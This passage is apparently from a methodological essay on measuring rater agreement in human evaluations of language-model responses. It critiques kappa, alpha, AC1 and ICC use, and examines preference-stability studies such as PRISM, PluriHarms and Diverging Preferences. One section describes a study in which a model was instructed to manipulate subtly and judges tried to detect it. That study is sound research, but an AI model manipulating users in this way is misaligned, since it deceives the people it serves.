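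The annotators' average faithfulness scores nevertheless correlated at 0.59 with a language-model judge's scores, which Hussain and Nielbo take as evidence that the annotators' scores contain information. This correlation is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.01. If that were the true reliability of one annotator, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.03, and its correlation with even a perfect judge could hardly exceed 0.17. The true agreement is probably higher than 0.01, and an interval around alpha would show by how much.

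The third case involves hidden instructions. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language-model judge detects manipulation better when it can compare a response with a more honest version. For each of 130 questions, three annotators saw an ordinary response, one written under an instruction to manipulate subtly, and a version of the manipulative response that the researchers had made more honest by altering the model's internal activity. Annotators picked the most and least manipulative responses and scored each response for correctness. Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for the four variables that record a single choice, 0.20 for the full ranking, and 0.12 for correctness.

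Eshuijs and colleagues say that the near-zero values largely reflect skew, because annotators judged the manipulative response worse than the ordinary one in 72% of ratings. Raters choosing independently at that rate would agree 60% of the time, and these annotators agreed 59% of the time. Skew can produce a low kappa even when raters agree on 90% of responses, but these annotators agreed much less often than that. AC1 would be about 0.31 for the same choices, although simulated raters who ignored the differences between questions produced majority votes at the observed rate. The annotators did show some agreement about individual questions, since their majority votes matched a language-model judge on 84% of questions without a tie, against 77% expected by chance.

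The result also depends on how researchers label the options. Suppose they had called the two responses A and B, with the letters assigned at random for each question. A would win about half the time, so chance agreement would be 50%, and the same choices would give a kappa of (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.18. When the labels are "manipulative" and "ordinary", the correction treats the annotators' shared view that manipulative responses are usually worse as chance agreement, so kappa measures only their agreement about the exceptions. In a study that compares cautious with authoritative responses, labelling by strategy can likewise produce a kappa near zero if most people prefer the authoritative response, even though that preference is clear.

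### What counts as good agreement

Many papers interpret coefficients with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) gives it in full:

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | No agreement |
| 0.01–0.20 | None to slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these boundaries arbitrary and did not derive them from any consequence of disagreement. Other conventions are stricter. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and James notes that medical researchers often want an ICC above 0.75. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but below all of these stricter thresholds. James also cites Wong and colleagues, who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks.

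Using the scale for AC1 adds another problem, because the scale was designed for kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses it to describe AC1 values between 0.782 and 0.947 as substantial to near-perfect. The lowest value, for surgery videos, comes with 83% agreement. If the reviewers had two labels, those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which is slight or fair on the same scale.

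A single threshold also can't suit every use of the ratings. Ratings with a kappa of 0.4 may be good enough to compare the average scores of two strategies over thousands of responses, because individual disagreements largely cancel out, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular response contains a dangerous dose.

Researchers should therefore name the coefficient and its form, and report it with the raw agreement and the distribution of scores. For two raters and two labels, readers can compute any of the coefficients for categories from the four counts in the example table. For a five-point scale, the share of ratings at each point would show a ceiling like the one in the encyclopedia study. Studies of strategies should report the distribution for each strategy separately, because pooling widely different responses can raise the coefficient.

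The coefficient also needs an interval, since many agreement checks use 100 responses or fewer. *Whose Safety?* uses a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient. The researchers did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. But a bootstrap can't add a combination of labels that is missing from the data. In the skewed example, the raters never both rejected the same response, so no resample can contain such a response, and kappa would never rise above zero.

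The better remedy is to collect more of the rare cases. For their main audit, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model score responses to candidate prompts from 1 to 5, then chose 20 prompts per guideline from across that range to include both compliant and non-compliant responses. Researchers can choose responses for a human agreement check the same way, as long as they report that the mix differs from ordinary use.

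## What agreement shows about the thing being rated

A high agreement coefficient means that raters reacted to the same features of the responses. It doesn't show which features those were, and two raters can agree perfectly while ignoring quality.

### Full agreement and no agreement

The table shows invented scores for four responses to the paracetamol question, written under an instruction to be cautious. Both raters in the first pair reward a confident manner and nothing else. In the second pair, one rater scores quality and the other scores adherence.

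| Response | First pair | Second pair: quality rater | Second pair: adherence rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative, 4 grams | 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Authoritative, 6 grams | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious, 4 grams | 2 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cautious, 6 grams | 2 and 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first two raters agree on everything, so kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation are all 1, but neither rater's score changes when the dose becomes dangerous.

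The second pair of raters agree on two of the four responses, as often as chance would predict, so their kappa is 0. Both worked carefully and would give the same scores next week, and each measured something the developer needs to know. Averaging their scores loses that information, because the correct authoritative response and the dangerous cautious one both get a 3.

Comparing the first pair's scores with an expert's may not expose the problem. If 80% of the authoritative responses and 40% of the cautious ones in a balanced sample are correct, the pair's scores will correlate with correctness at 0.41, even though neither rater checked a dose. Planting errors equally often under both strategies would reduce that correlation to zero.

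Real raters are rarely so extreme, but the lawyers who matched their colleagues' majority 66.2% of the time were probably agreeing partly about length.

### Splitting the variance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and 1970s to separate the sources of variation in a set of scores. Here is an invented study with equal numbers of cautious and authoritative responses:

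| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between strategies | 0.8 | 67% |
| Differences between responses within a strategy | 0.1 | 8% |
| Rater disagreement and error | 0.3 | 25% |

The variance of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.8 points between the two strategies' average scores. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is the share of variance that comes from the responses. Over the whole study, that includes differences between strategies. Within one strategy, it doesn't:

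$$\text{overall} = \frac{0.8+0.1}{0.8+0.1+0.3} = 0.75 \qquad \text{within a strategy} = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.3} = 0.25$$

The raters agree well that one strategy scores higher than the other, but they agree much less about which cautious responses are better than others. Within a strategy, averaging the scores of nine raters would raise reliability to 0.75, the same as a single rater's reliability over the whole study.

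Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. A developer who wants to pick the best cautious response, or train a reward model to do so, needs the 0.25 figure. Researchers should therefore compute agreement within each strategy as well as overall. This would reveal the problem with the first pair of raters, whose scores do not vary within a strategy, because their coefficient would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

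Low agreement within a strategy can also mean that the responses were about equally good, so raters had little difference to agree on. Planted errors help here too, because if half of the cautious responses give a dangerous dose and agreement is still low, the raters are the more likely explanation.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of nine people's ratings of 300 responses. The researchers reasonably treat those averages as a stable reference for testing language-model judges. But a coefficient that high, pooled across different kinds of response, could still hide disagreement within each kind if the kinds differed enough from one another.

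If every rater scores several responses under each strategy, the researcher can also split the 0.3. Perhaps 0.05 is leniency, 0.15 is differences in which strategy people prefer, and 0.10 is everything else. The differences in preference limit how well the study can estimate the strategy effect for people in general. With ten raters, they alone give the gap between strategies a standard error of √(2 × 0.15 / 10) = 0.17 points, which only adding raters would reduce, however many responses each person scores.

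### Asking the same person twice

None of these figures shows whether an individual rater holds a stable view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before combining anyone's ratings. They distinguish four kinds of response to a rating question:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to give a score. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time.
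- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change with the wording.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the scale or didn't read the response.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, interpreting constructed preferences cautiously, fixing the process that caused the artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

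To look for these in existing data, they needed people who had rated the same or similar things more than once. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

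Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts. They paired prompts rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

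### What the similarity thresholds let in

Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, people may have given different scores because they were rating different responses.

An appendix reports 43,933 pairs in PRISM at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, but does not explain why this count differs from the 683. The larger set may include responses that several models gave to the same prompt, which participants saw together and were supposed to tell apart.

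The PluriHarms threshold is looser and yields only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and four different in harmfulness. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks which personal details it records. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher counts as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure but as consistent in the paper's later analysis. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies behind that figure seem to be of this kind. The later analysis counts only clear reversals of the expected order and differences of over 30 points between equivalent prompts, which leaves 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

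Even the pairs treated as equivalent may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt at increasing levels of harm and kept at most two, so two similar prompts may have come from different levels. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent. The whole group also rated the first request higher, at 79.6 against 64.7.

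### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. The researchers classified these cases by reading the content and the scores.

| Kind | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
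| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the prompt | 91, 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The percentages describe only large inconsistencies. A person who rated the same response 80 and then 82 could not enter the sample, so the sample excludes stable preferences by design. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

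The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving opinions, values or tasks. This pattern follows largely from how Ghafouri and colleagues defined their categories, though they treat it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

Some of the repeats may have been rated together rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model, and a model can produce the same text twice. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanks the model for its advice, receives two identical replies about investing money, and scores one 100 and the other 50. Those replies probably appeared on one screen, not in two conversations. Someone who sees identical responses together may lower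 one score just to pick a favourite, without having changed their mind.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The analysis measures a person's inconsistency by dividing the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of their ratings on random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a person who tells them apart may look less consistent than one who reacts only to the theme.

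The researchers simulated verdicts by drawing five raters for each of 150 prompts and calling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure probably combines the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent raters reversed only 11.3% of verdicts.

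Chance could account for some of these reversals, since PluriHarms favours borderline prompts by design and five other raters might well decide differently. Repeating the simulation with random halves of the raters would show how many reversals chance could explain.

Filtering also changes the mean rating by over 13 points, according to the abstract. In the appendix, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

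### Replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models of noise could account for these inconsistencies. They reply that a score reflecting no preference needs different treatment from one that varies with the wording. Their reply is persuasive whatever the true percentages are, because no model can recover a preference that a person never had.

Their reply to another objection, that raters were inattentive, is weaker. They point out that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. But an attentive person with no opinion about "Hello" and a bored person clicking at random would produce much the same scores.

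Critics may also object to the cost of checking for stability. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting ratings by stability improves reward models, or how common the problem is in other datasets.

Planned repeats give clearer evidence than repeats that researchers happen to find. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" ratings were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which one response was rated "much better".

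Broader views about how AI should behave may last longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own descriptions of those views. Of these, 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words. When the same people rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

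A repeat rate also provides a benchmark for agreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes, each as changeable as the ten in the three-day test, would agree only about 68% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev had no repeat rate when they compared their students' individual scores with the same students' pairwise choices. The two formats implied the same preference 60% of the time, which they took as a sign that scores and choices may measure different things. But two different students agreed only 54% of the time when both gave scores and 59% when both made choices. If students would often change their answers when repeating the same format, that alone could explain the 60%.

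### Stable raters with different questions in mind

Consistent ratings can still be wrong. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its judgments of research articles more reliably than people did, and warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

People can also be consistent with themselves while differing from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rescored a pair after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point. Yet they agreed less with one another about overall similarity and meaning than about form.

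Repeating the question cannot show whether one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because each will repeat their own answer.

*Differential item functioning*, a check from educational and psychological testing, can reveal such differences. It identifies questions that two groups answer differently even when they are matched on the trait the test is meant to measure. To adapt it to ratings, a researcher could compare how two groups rate responses that plainly answer the user's question with how they rate responses that comfort the user but leave out the answer. Suppose both groups average 4.0 on the first kind, so neither is more lenient, but on the second kind one group averages 4.2 and the other 2.4. That 1.8-point difference would suggest that the two groups apply "helpful" differently.

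The check requires groups the researcher can identify in advance, such as people from different countries, and it will miss differences within a group. It also doesn't show whether the groups read the word differently or read it the same way but disagree about whether comfort helps.

Interviews can help distinguish these explanations. The interviewer asks what the rater understood by "helpful" and how they chose a score. A clearer question would help a rater who says "I thought you meant kind," but it would not change the view of one who understood the question and thinks comfort matters more than facts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters for important datasets. People do not always know why they gave a score, so interviews work best alongside comparisons of the ratings.

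### Disagreement as information

Developers often take a majority vote or drop contested pairs, which treats disagreement as error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement reflects differing tastes. They examined the individual judgments behind two datasets: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, with three to five. After excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

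The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. An unclear request was a factor in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%.

These causes are the researchers' interpretations, not the raters' own explanations. Two responses may differ in length even though people disagreed about them for another reason. When three of the researchers labelled the same new pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6, so the causes were not always obvious.

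Ignoring disagreement can favour one strategy over another. A language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed on a preference (73.1%). In another test on unclear requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues consider both strategies reasonable, but training on such scores would discourage a model from asking a question first.

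They also trained reward models to predict a range of values for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. One version chose the preferred response about as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was better at recognising divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it would identify the divided one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing.

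Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks exclude examples on which raters disagree. A study of strategies should keep them, because disagreement over how cautious a response should be shows that the effect of strategy on ratings differs from person to person.

It is harder to establish whether such splits reflect lasting values. Li and colleagues also treat disagreement as information, and found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits predicted their harm ratings, but explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. The researchers point out that most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. The remaining disagreement could come from values they did not measure, different readings of "harmful", or unstable judgments. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats that would help separate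 these explanations.

A study of cautious and authoritative responses could show each rater some pairs twice. Suppose two raters choose the same response in 55% of pairs. If each repeats their own choice 90% of the time, they have stable but different preferences, or are consistently answering different questions. If each repeats it only 57% of the time, even two people with identical tastes would agree only about that often, and a reward model built to represent both raters' preferences would mostly fit noise.
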